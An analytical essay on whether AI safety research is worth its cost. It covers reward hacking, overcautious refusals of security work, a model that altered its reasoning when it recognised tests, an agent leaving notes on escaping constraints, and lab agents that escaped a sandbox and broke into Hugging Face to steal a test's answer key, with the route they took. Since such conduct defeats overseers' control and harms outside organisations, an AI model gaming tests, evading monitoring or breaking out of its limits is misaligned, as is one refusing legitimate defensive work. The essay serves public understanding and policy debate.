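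The problems seen in earlier AI systems, at least, have reappeared in later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recall an agent, unrelated to language models, that was trained on a boat-racing game and circled one spot forever because hitting the same targets scored more points than finishing the race. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company to get the answers to a test. In both cases, training had rewarded a score, and the system found a way to get it that its makers hadn't intended. Researchers who understood the boat agent's failure could describe the later one fairly well, but that understanding didn't give them a way to fix it.

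The sceptics have better evidence against the remedies that safety research offers. For years developers have monitored models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, it found this reasoning harder to monitor than the previous model's, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Astra sometimes recognised the test and altered its explanations to suit it. Monitoring still works on complex tasks, where Astra struggles to hide its reasoning, but a method that weakens within one generation is a poor choice for systems several generations away. This favours research on the newest available models, which is also the most expensive kind.

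### Refusals and delays

The sceptics' most concrete complaint is that safety measures make products worse for people with legitimate needs. In The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, Ng described a case from his own team. The team asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source agent it had just released. Both refused, one by stopping work early and the other by proposing to continue with a less capable model. The team finished the review with two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, whose weights anyone can download and run.

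Ng wrote that he could see no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. Attackers already have AI agents to search for flaws, and the refusals hinder defenders. When staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to analyse the July break-in, Claude models blocked their requests because the logs contained live attack commands. The staff used GLM 5.2 instead to rebuild a timeline of about 17,600 events.

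Simple arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. It then blocks about 2,000 honest requests, which make up more than 95 percent of everything it blocks. A stricter classifier would catch at most five more malicious requests and would probably block many more honest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the approach can work at all. *At a glance*, their index of essays, summarizes one from 2024 by comparing a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that can't do bad things.

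Labs can block fewer honest users by improving their classifiers. One that wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of honest requests would block about 200 people instead of 2,000. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, which it released in July, lets users scan source code for vulnerabilities and falls back to a weaker model less often than Claude Fable 5 did. OpenAI has added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders more access. Ng's complaint is a good argument against crude filters, but not against alignment research, which doesn't block anybody's requests. Safety work also produces better filters.

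The other part of the argument is that if safety work slows a careful lab, a careless or hostile one may take the lead and make the world less safe. Donald Trump has opposed slowing American AI, arguing that it is in a race with China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, says companies can move quickly and pause when a system isn't safe.

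Safety research probably slows AI labs only modestly. If Anthropic moved the 6 percent of its research compute that goes to safety into capability research, and progress rose in proportion to compute, a year's progress would arrive about 22 days sooner. The gain would likely be smaller, because the company would have no more good ideas or capability researchers than before. Mozilla estimated in September that leading American models were a little over four months ahead of the models anyone can download, many of which are Chinese. That lead is short enough for a long pause to matter, but giving up safety research would extend it by less than a fifth.

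### Warnings and commercial interest

Another charge is that labs exaggerate the danger for profit. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Here, the rules would be so costly that only large companies could follow them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market, said in September 2026 that the labs had no lasting advantage over competitors and were "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". LeCun fears regulatory capture more than extinction, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini,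 2026).

One argument is that AI labs would profit from strict rules and that frightening stories about AI lead to such rules, so the stories are probably false or exaggerated. On this view, safety research is an expensive form of publicity.

Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, makes a milder and more convincing case. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the labs' views about safety are "very genuinely held", but he worries that companies with a commercial stake get to define what counts as safe, and he warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that the labs called for a slowdown when cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. She thinks both real concern and commercial anxiety motivate the labs.

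There is good evidence that the fear is not an act. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone within the decade and that "This is not a marketing stunt". In his posts, reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he also says that senior people tone down their fears for the press. thezvi argues that labs using fear as publicity would hardly discourage employees from talking about it, or leave the most worried ones feeling that they must resign to speak. LeCun himself calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is hard to reconcile with Ng's view that they are a wave of PR.

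These resignations are better evidence about researchers than about executives, who can both believe in the danger and profit from the rules. The policies that executives ask for are a little more informative. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes Anthropic's chief executive for asking too little. He estimated that powerful AI was one or two years away, yet he wanted transparency rules first and binding ones later. Light transparency rules would do little to keep out competitors. But by November 2026, Amodei was also calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or bodies they license, which would burden small developers more.

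The labs' motives don't settle whether the danger is real. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, and Ng promotes open models and has released an agent that runs on them. A company that wanted only to scare legislators could do it with essays and interviews, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars on experiments. If the capture charge is true, then, outsiders should expect plenty of warnings and little research, and the remedy would be to make labs prove what they spend on it. Von Thun suggests a similar remedy, pointing to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

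### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents in which labs' agents entered other organisations' systems are the best available test of these arguments. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases that four labs acknowledged.

| Lab | Date made public | What its agents did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into three unnamed organisations, as staff found when they reviewed 141,000 test runs |
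| Meta | 5 August | Broke into another company after a "misconfiguration" in a contractor's test gave the model internet access |
| Google | 18 September | Broke into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding them in a public repository in two |

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability by reducing their usual refusals and running them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an agent receives a known software flaw and writes code to exploit it. OpenAI also switched off safeguards, including monitoring meant to catch an agent acting outside its sandbox. The sandbox had one connection to the internet, through a server that fetched software packages. The agents escaped through an unknown flaw in that server. They then took over another company's system, worked out that Hugging Face probably held the ExploitGym answers,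 and uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on Hugging Face's machines. They found credentials there and used them to reach the database and read the answer key.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes a message that one agent posted before the escape: "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" The message reads like a student deciding to cheat, with no sign of a plan to seize power.

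LeCun says, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and calls the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed". He is right about the sandboxes. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that known control methods would have prevented the attack, and Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames management, although Recorded Future sells security services and gains when companies see incidents that way. LeCun's claim about the agents is only partly true. OpenAI asked them to solve hacking problems. Nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face, and the sandbox existed to keep them from attacking anyone. They pursued their assigned goal but ignored the limits on how to reach it.

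A better sandbox would have contained the behaviour without removing it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in July that all five frontier models it examined tried to cheat in 8 to 14 percent of runs on its hacking tests. It considers those rates a lower bound. In about half of the runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, the model attacked a system other than its target. Disregard for limits was therefore common across models, at least in tests that invite hacking.

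These cases count heavily against the claim that ordinary safeguards will appear without much effort. Four of the richest companies in the industry failed to keep agents inside their own tests, and the break-ins by Google's agents became public four months later, after a newspaper asked about them. The victims' defences had gaps too. Agents got into Hugging Face on a Saturday, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

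The break-ins are awkward for advocates too, because they happened during tests, and most analysts would count testing for dangerous abilities as safety work. Safety spending therefore created the opportunity for the harm. A lab that runs such tests needs to spend enough on containment to run them safely, and a small, hurried testing programme could be worse than none.

The incidents also don't prove that a catastrophe is coming. The damage was relatively small, and the agents were poor at hiding their tracks. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes a human kind of rebellion to software. Some reports are more troubling but rest on weaker evidence. Reuters' sources described an agent inside OpenAI that left notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints, apparently for later versions of itself. Platformer's *A big week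 for AI denialism* relays that story and notes that Reuters couldn't link it to the July attack.

Suppose an open-minded person gives a 10 percent chance to the view that AI built in this way will probably end in catastrophe. She thinks break-ins like these had a 90 percent chance of happening by now if that view is right, and a 60 percent chance if labs are merely careless and catastrophe is unlikely. The break-ins should then raise her 10 percent to about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, but the shift will be small under any numbers that make the break-ins likely on both views. They are much stronger evidence against a third view, that companies could be trusted to contain their agents, because break-ins were unlikely if that view was right.

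### Too little time to succeed

The second group of critics accepts the danger but thinks the research is futile. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. thezvi credits the book with convincing the congressman Greg Casar.

They argue that developers don't design a modern AI's goals but train a huge network until it performs well, without being able to tell what goals it has acquired. In their view, a system far more capable than people, with even slightly different goals, would resist correction and succeed. Alignment would therefore have to work the first time, but current methods are unreliable even on models that people can still switch off. Because capabilities advance much faster than understanding of what goals these systems have, they conclude that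 a larger safety budget would change little and that the only sensible policy is to stop. Within weeks of OpenAI's pledge, Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur and commentator, reached the same conclusion in an opinion piece for The Information whose headline urged the company to pause instead.

Some people inside the labs accept much of the first premise. Clark has written that the technology is "more akin to something grown than something made" and that its makers don't fully understand it. The premise about pace also has support. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025.

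Amodei gave the labs' reply on 30 November 2026, when he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. He called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also wrote that he believes safe AI is possible, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The difficulty with that promise is that the people who would have to change their minds run a company that had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier.

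Measured progress gives the reply some support. On one of OpenAI's internal tests of how models behave when they operate a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Astra was also the model that recognised tests and adjusted its explanations, so part of the improvement may come from Astra behaving better when it is observed. The result also came from OpenAI itself, and one test can't show how a much more capable successor would behave.

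Safety research isn't necessarily a waste even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the odds. A pause would do little good unless researchers used the time to learn how to align later systems. Research that exposes failures can also help bring a pause about. After the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, members of Congress dropped in on a meeting in Washington to ask Soares how much time was left. The futility argument is stronger against a safety budget that lets a lab keep to its schedule while its researchers work on a problem they have no realistic chance of solving by the deadline.

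### Safety teams as cover

Shapira later argued that safety work is actively harmful. In a debate that Albergotti quoted, he granted that Anthropic's employees are sincere but called the company "arguably the biggest offenders at tractability washing", meaning that it makes an unsolved problem look manageable. He argued that if people who fear AI are willing to build it, everyone else can feel entitled to build it too. In his view, safety teams also speed up the race by reassuring regulators and attracting idealistic engineers. His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence.

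This argument depends on what would happen if the safety staff left, and OpenAI's experience is a partial test. It lost its Superalignment team and many of its other long-term risk researchers in 2024, yet the power capacity of its data centres roughly tripled in 2025. Customers and investors were evidently willing to keep paying without the team. Resigning publicly may have more effect than resigning quietly. Coxon's first post drew 172 million views, and the pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week of that period as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

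Safety staff can do more than make a lab look respectable if managers listen to them even when it is expensive. Managers refused to give the Superalignment team even the chips. But in September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, giving up revenue from a finished model.

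## Arguments that safety research is an essential investment

Advocates of safety research usually begin with the calculation that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. If a catastrophe would cost L, and a research programme lowers its probability by Δp, the research saves Δp × L on average. It is worth its price s when

Δp × L > s

Dividing s by L gives the break-even cut, which is the smallest reduction in probability that would justify the spending.

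Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that Brockman described OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 in court in May. Suppose OpenAI gave a tenth of that, $5 billion, to safety research, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. The research would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000, for example from 1 percent to 0.995 percent.

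The argument applies even to people who think catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at one in 1,000 should still approve the $5 billion if it would remove a twentieth of that risk.

### A loss that falls mostly on other people

Everyone would share the $100 trillion loss, and OpenAI's owners would bear only a small part of it. If their share were $1 trillion, their break-even cut would be 0.5 percentage points, a hundred times larger. Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on outsiders an externality, such as the loss of fish downstream when a factory dumps waste in a river to save the disposal fee.

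| Cut in the probability of catastrophe | Value to the lab | Value to the world | Who gains from paying $5 billion for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | $10 million | $1 billion | Nobody |
| 0.01 points | $100 million | $10 billion | The world |
| 0.1 points | $1 billion | $100 billion | The world |
| 1 point | $10 billion | $1 trillion | The world and the lab |

If research would lower the risk of catastrophe by between 0.005 and 0.5 percentage points, a lab that considered only its owners' money would reject it, even though the world should want it done. Making labs liable for the harm they cause wouldn't solve this, because a court can't collect $100 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. Publishing the research weakens the incentive further, since rivals benefit without sharing the cost.

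The $1 trillion figure excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to the people who run labs and to their families. Some of them evidently care about this a great deal, so labs may spend more than the table suggests. But the gap makes the expected-loss argument stronger as a case for public money or binding rules than as advice to shareholders.

Fox (2025) drew the same conclusion in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*. He works on AI policy at the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, and wants governments to sharply increase their funding for alignment research. He argues that current spending is so low that many easy gains must remain, and that modest increases would achieve a lot. That was a reasonable guess in March 2025, but labs' compute has grown severalfold since then, and some of the easy gains may already have been made.

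### Guesses behind the calculation

Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, and the effect of spending on it is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's published share implied that it spent about $350 million a quarter on compute for safety research, but no one can say whether a quarter's spending lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point or not at all. The next billion dollars would presumably achieve less than the last, as researchers run out of good ideas. Some safety work can even do harm, as the labs found when their agents broke out of tests.

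The test also compares research only with doing nothing. A project can pass it easily and still be a poor use of $5 billion if spending the same money on better security for the model's files, or on a government inspectorate, would lower the risk further.

Very large stakes create a different problem, because the calculation no longer helps anyone choose between projects. Some advocates count all the people who might ever live, which could raise L a millionfold or more. At a million times $100 trillion, the $5 billion would break even at one chance in 20 billion. Almost any proposal passes that test, including useless ones, because nobody can rule out so small an effect.

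In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley accept a version of this objection. They write that democratic governments can't base policy on the argument from future generations, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. In their view, standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

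### Jones's estimate for the whole economy

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk that AI kills everyone at least that high. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

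In his model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of T years. If society spends a share x of its income on prevention, the remaining risk is

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. Society should raise its spending until the last dollar is worth as much in lower risk as it would have been in consumption. For the best share s, this means

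s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first guesses cautiously that effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1 percent, and a life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. The product of these numbers is 1.8 percent of GDP.

For the full calculation, he assumes a risk of 1 percent after ten years and that spending can remove half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time changes the result considerably.

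| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

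More effective spending can lower the best share because society needs less money to do most of the job.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random assumptions, including initial risks anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 percent of them, mostly runs in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

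He multiplies three numbers to test whether any spending is worthwhile: the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and what society would pay to remove all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best budget is zero. His main assumptions give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending worked only a fifth as well, the product would fall to 0.6, which is too low to justify any spending.

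The large percentages are probably wrong, because they don't fit the value of life that Jones starts from. At his figure of $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8 percent for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy appears to come from measuring the value of life in years of consumption while counting ten years of spending as one. With that corrected, the product in the test falls from 3 to 0.3, and on Jones's main assumptions society should spend nothing.

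This weakens the headline figures more than the case for spending a few billion dollars. By Jones's measure, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth about $3.4 quadrillion, so $5 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1.5 in a million. In his model it would lower the risk by only 0.6 in a million, because he assumes that removing half the removable risk takes a year's GDP, roughly $29 trillion. To break even, the first few billion would need to be about two and a half times as effective as he assumes. If Fox is right about easy gains, they probably would be, but nobody has measured it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

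### The call for a third of research budgets

According to Gan's summary, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and his co-authors called in *Science* in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

A third is more than five times the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic measured in July 2026, though "ethical use" may cover work that Anthropic didn't count, and a budget includes salaries as well as compute. If research takes 60 percent of a lab's compute, as Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2025, a third of research compute would be a fifth of the lab's total, which happens to be the share many people thought OpenAI had promised in 2023.

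The one-third figure appears to be a judgement about priorities. To derive it, the group would have needed to know how quickly the risk falls as a lab raises its safety share from 5 percent to 10 and then to 30, which nobody has measured. The evidence would have supported a quarter or a half about as well. A round number may still be useful as a demand on companies that were giving far less, because it is easy to remember and, if labs publish their figures, easy to check.

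### How a race lowers safety

The externality would lead a lab to spend too little on safety even if it had no rivals. Competition can push spending even lower, below what the labs themselves would prefer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this happens in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

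Suppose two teams compete with μ and e both at 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins about 60 percent of the time and its AI works in 90 percent of those wins, which raises its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team's expected payoff falls to about 0.4, which gives it a reason to cut its own safety.

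To see where the cutting stops, suppose every team has reached the same level s and one of them considers a further small cut of ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team avoids the loss e from seeing a rival succeed. Against this, the team would have won one race in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and it now runs an extra risk ε in those races. Teams stop cutting when the gain, ε × s × e/μ, equals the cost, ε/n. That happens at

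s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The two teams therefore end up at a safety level of 0.5, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it was when both were fully safe. A team that raised its safety alone would do slightly worse still, so both would gladly sign an agreement to raise safety together.

With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between teams lowers it to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two. A higher μ also lowers the chance, because skill then matters more than haste. But if two teams learn how capable they both are before choosing how much risk to take, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival has the most to gain from taking risks.

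These percentages come from invented units and don't estimate the real danger. The model also assumes that a single team wins, that the winner's safety level alone decides what happens to everyone, and that teams choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) raises the problem of one-time choices for this line of work in general. Real labs watch one another for years, so each can reward a rival for showing restraint or respond when it rushes.

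Repeated choices don't automatically produce restraint, though. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind led to unsafe choices. The volunteers' general appetite for risk couldn't explain those choices on its own. The volunteers had far less at stake than a chief executive does, so this only modestly supports the theory.

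### Racing when nobody expects to gain

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warned that companies could cut safety until winning was barely worthwhile. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that they may go further. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As the number of firms rises, each puts a larger share into speed. Past a critical number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI would bring them a loss on average.

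Wioletta Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had helped build the technology, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would account for executives who warn of disaster while spending billions on AI. It would also explain why they call for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves competitive pressure that no firm can escape alone. Critics who treat those calls as a bid for regulatory capture need some way to distinguish that motive from a wish to relieve the pressure.

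The critical number also affects what happens when labs get more compute. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can still lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed, but they raise the risk when there are many. Restricting chips could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in an industry with only a few leading labs.

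Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to estimate how much racing matters. The model follows three labs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months if they race, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that best serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1 percent.

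Each racing lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. Gan finds that this externality matters less than the contest for commercial leadership. Removing the contest first closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the externality is removed first, and its average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

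He finds that forcing all the racing labs to raise the share of compute they spend on safety from 5 percent to 25 percent would lower the risk from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the one from slowing down together.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters chose both numbers by judgement. He then set the strength of competition so that labs would put half their compute into capability research. His figures therefore can't show that real labs are racing this hard, but they suggest how much the labs could gain from an agreement if the race is that intense.

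The two models also differ on what one careful lab can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think that if a firm convincingly commits to more safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, labs slow down only part of the way when one of them holds back, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic had made a commitment of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. If the company couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level, it had to pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. This obligation applied regardless of what other labs did.

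Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. The policy attributes this to a "collective action problem", meaning that the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while the others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

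This resembles the reasoning of the two teams in the race model, but it may not be a clean example. According to the policy, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation. In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) listed other difficulties, some of which a company without rivals would still have faced. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. The federal government had shown little interest in safety. One company might also be unable to provide the protections for the highest levels, including security strong enough to keep out the most capable state hackers.

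The old pledge also concerned when to stop, and dropping it didn't cut anyone's compute. The new version added some duties, such as publishing a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in certain cases. But Anthropic lost a reason to fund safety work ahead of time. Under the old rule, late protections would have halted the company's main business, so the safety teams could argue that their chips protected the next model's launch date. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons.

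Anthropic replaced the pledge with a set of safety measures it plans to carry out regardless and a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to follow the stricter set when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles the agreement that both teams in the model would sign. But if every lab attaches the same condition, each can wait for the others, so someone outside the labs has to check them all at once. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for audits of safety controls, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed, and the labs in his model would race under it as before.

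In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model without any such agreement, so a lab can still pause alone if its leaders want to. But a standing commitment gave rivals more reason to slow down than a decision Anthropic can reverse a month later.

### Competition that rewards reliability

Models that treat AI development as a race leave out most of what customers want. A company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts will pay more for one that follows instructions and doesn't delete records. A lab known for reliability can therefore gain business from its safety work, and its rivals then have to match that work.

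Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and offers its own policy as evidence. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. These companies did imitate Anthropic, but adopting a similar policy costs much less than matching a safety research budget. Lawmakers, who were beginning to take an interest in the same period, may also have influenced them.

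Coming first may also be worth less than it is in the models. Writers for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that AI competition has no finish line. Knowledge leaks quickly, so a leader's advances help its competitors catch up, and AI products have few of the network effects that keep users tied to a dominant service. In the two-team model, that means lower enmity, since losing a round matters less when there will be another. The race between those teams produced no disasters when enmity was halved.

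Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing firms may deploy a system too early to gain the advantages of moving first, but may also wait so they can learn from a rival's experiments at no cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is another example of how much these results depend on a model's assumptions. In an earlier model, weak safety regulation could backfire, but the effect did not appear once the new model included bargaining between an AI provider and the competing firms that buy from it.

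The reply works best for harms that customers can see and would suffer themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that labs have some profit motive for safety if the market or the threat of regulation demands it, but expects fierce competition to distort the balance. A bank can compare how often two agents make unauthorised payments, and it keeps the whole benefit of choosing the better one. It has much less reason to pay extra for an agent from a lab whose research makes a worldwide catastrophe slightly less likely, because the bank and all its competitors would get that protection even if it bought from the other lab. Competition should therefore produce a good deal of safety training and security, but much less research on aligning systems that nobody is selling yet.

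## Whether safety work and product work help or hinder each other

Safety work can improve the product, though arguments over the safety budget usually assume that a chip used for safety does nothing for the product. In OpenAI's best-known alignment project, in 2022, the alignment team that Leike co-led trained the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. The resulting model answered customers' requests much better, and the extra training took a small fraction of the compute used to train GPT-3.

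### How InstructGPT improved the product

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from helping users. When a user asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

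About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. From these rankings a smaller model, the reward model, learned to give any answer a score r, such that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time, and if it scores two points more, about 88 percent. In the last step, the main model answered new prompts, and training pushed it towards answers with higher scores. A penalty for straying too far from the imitation-trained version discouraged the model from exploiting errors in the scores.

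Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is a quadrillion operations a second for a full day. The imitation step took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning 60, together less than 2 percent of GPT-3's total. These figures cover only the final training runs, but the team says the whole project, including data and experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

The contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when it had to work from a given text. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment was then a better investment than larger models, at least for the tasks their customers used the models for.

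Much of the improvement was in usefulness, though. During training, the contractors put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, and InstructGPT mostly followed instructions, even when doing so could hurt someone. It was no less biased than GPT-3 and, when asked to be toxic, wrote more toxic text.

InstructGPT's training made it worse than GPT-3 at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. This is an alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time lost by making a model safer. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step of training, but InstructGPT still lagged on translation and two reading tests. The team worried about even a small tax because developers might not adopt a method with a high one.

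OpenAI used much the same method to make ChatGPT, which it released that November. Alignment research therefore had a very large spillover, meaning an effect of safety work on capability or of capability work on safety. The research probably also intensified the race, since ChatGPT's success attracted customers, investors and competitors.

### The tax on reasoning models

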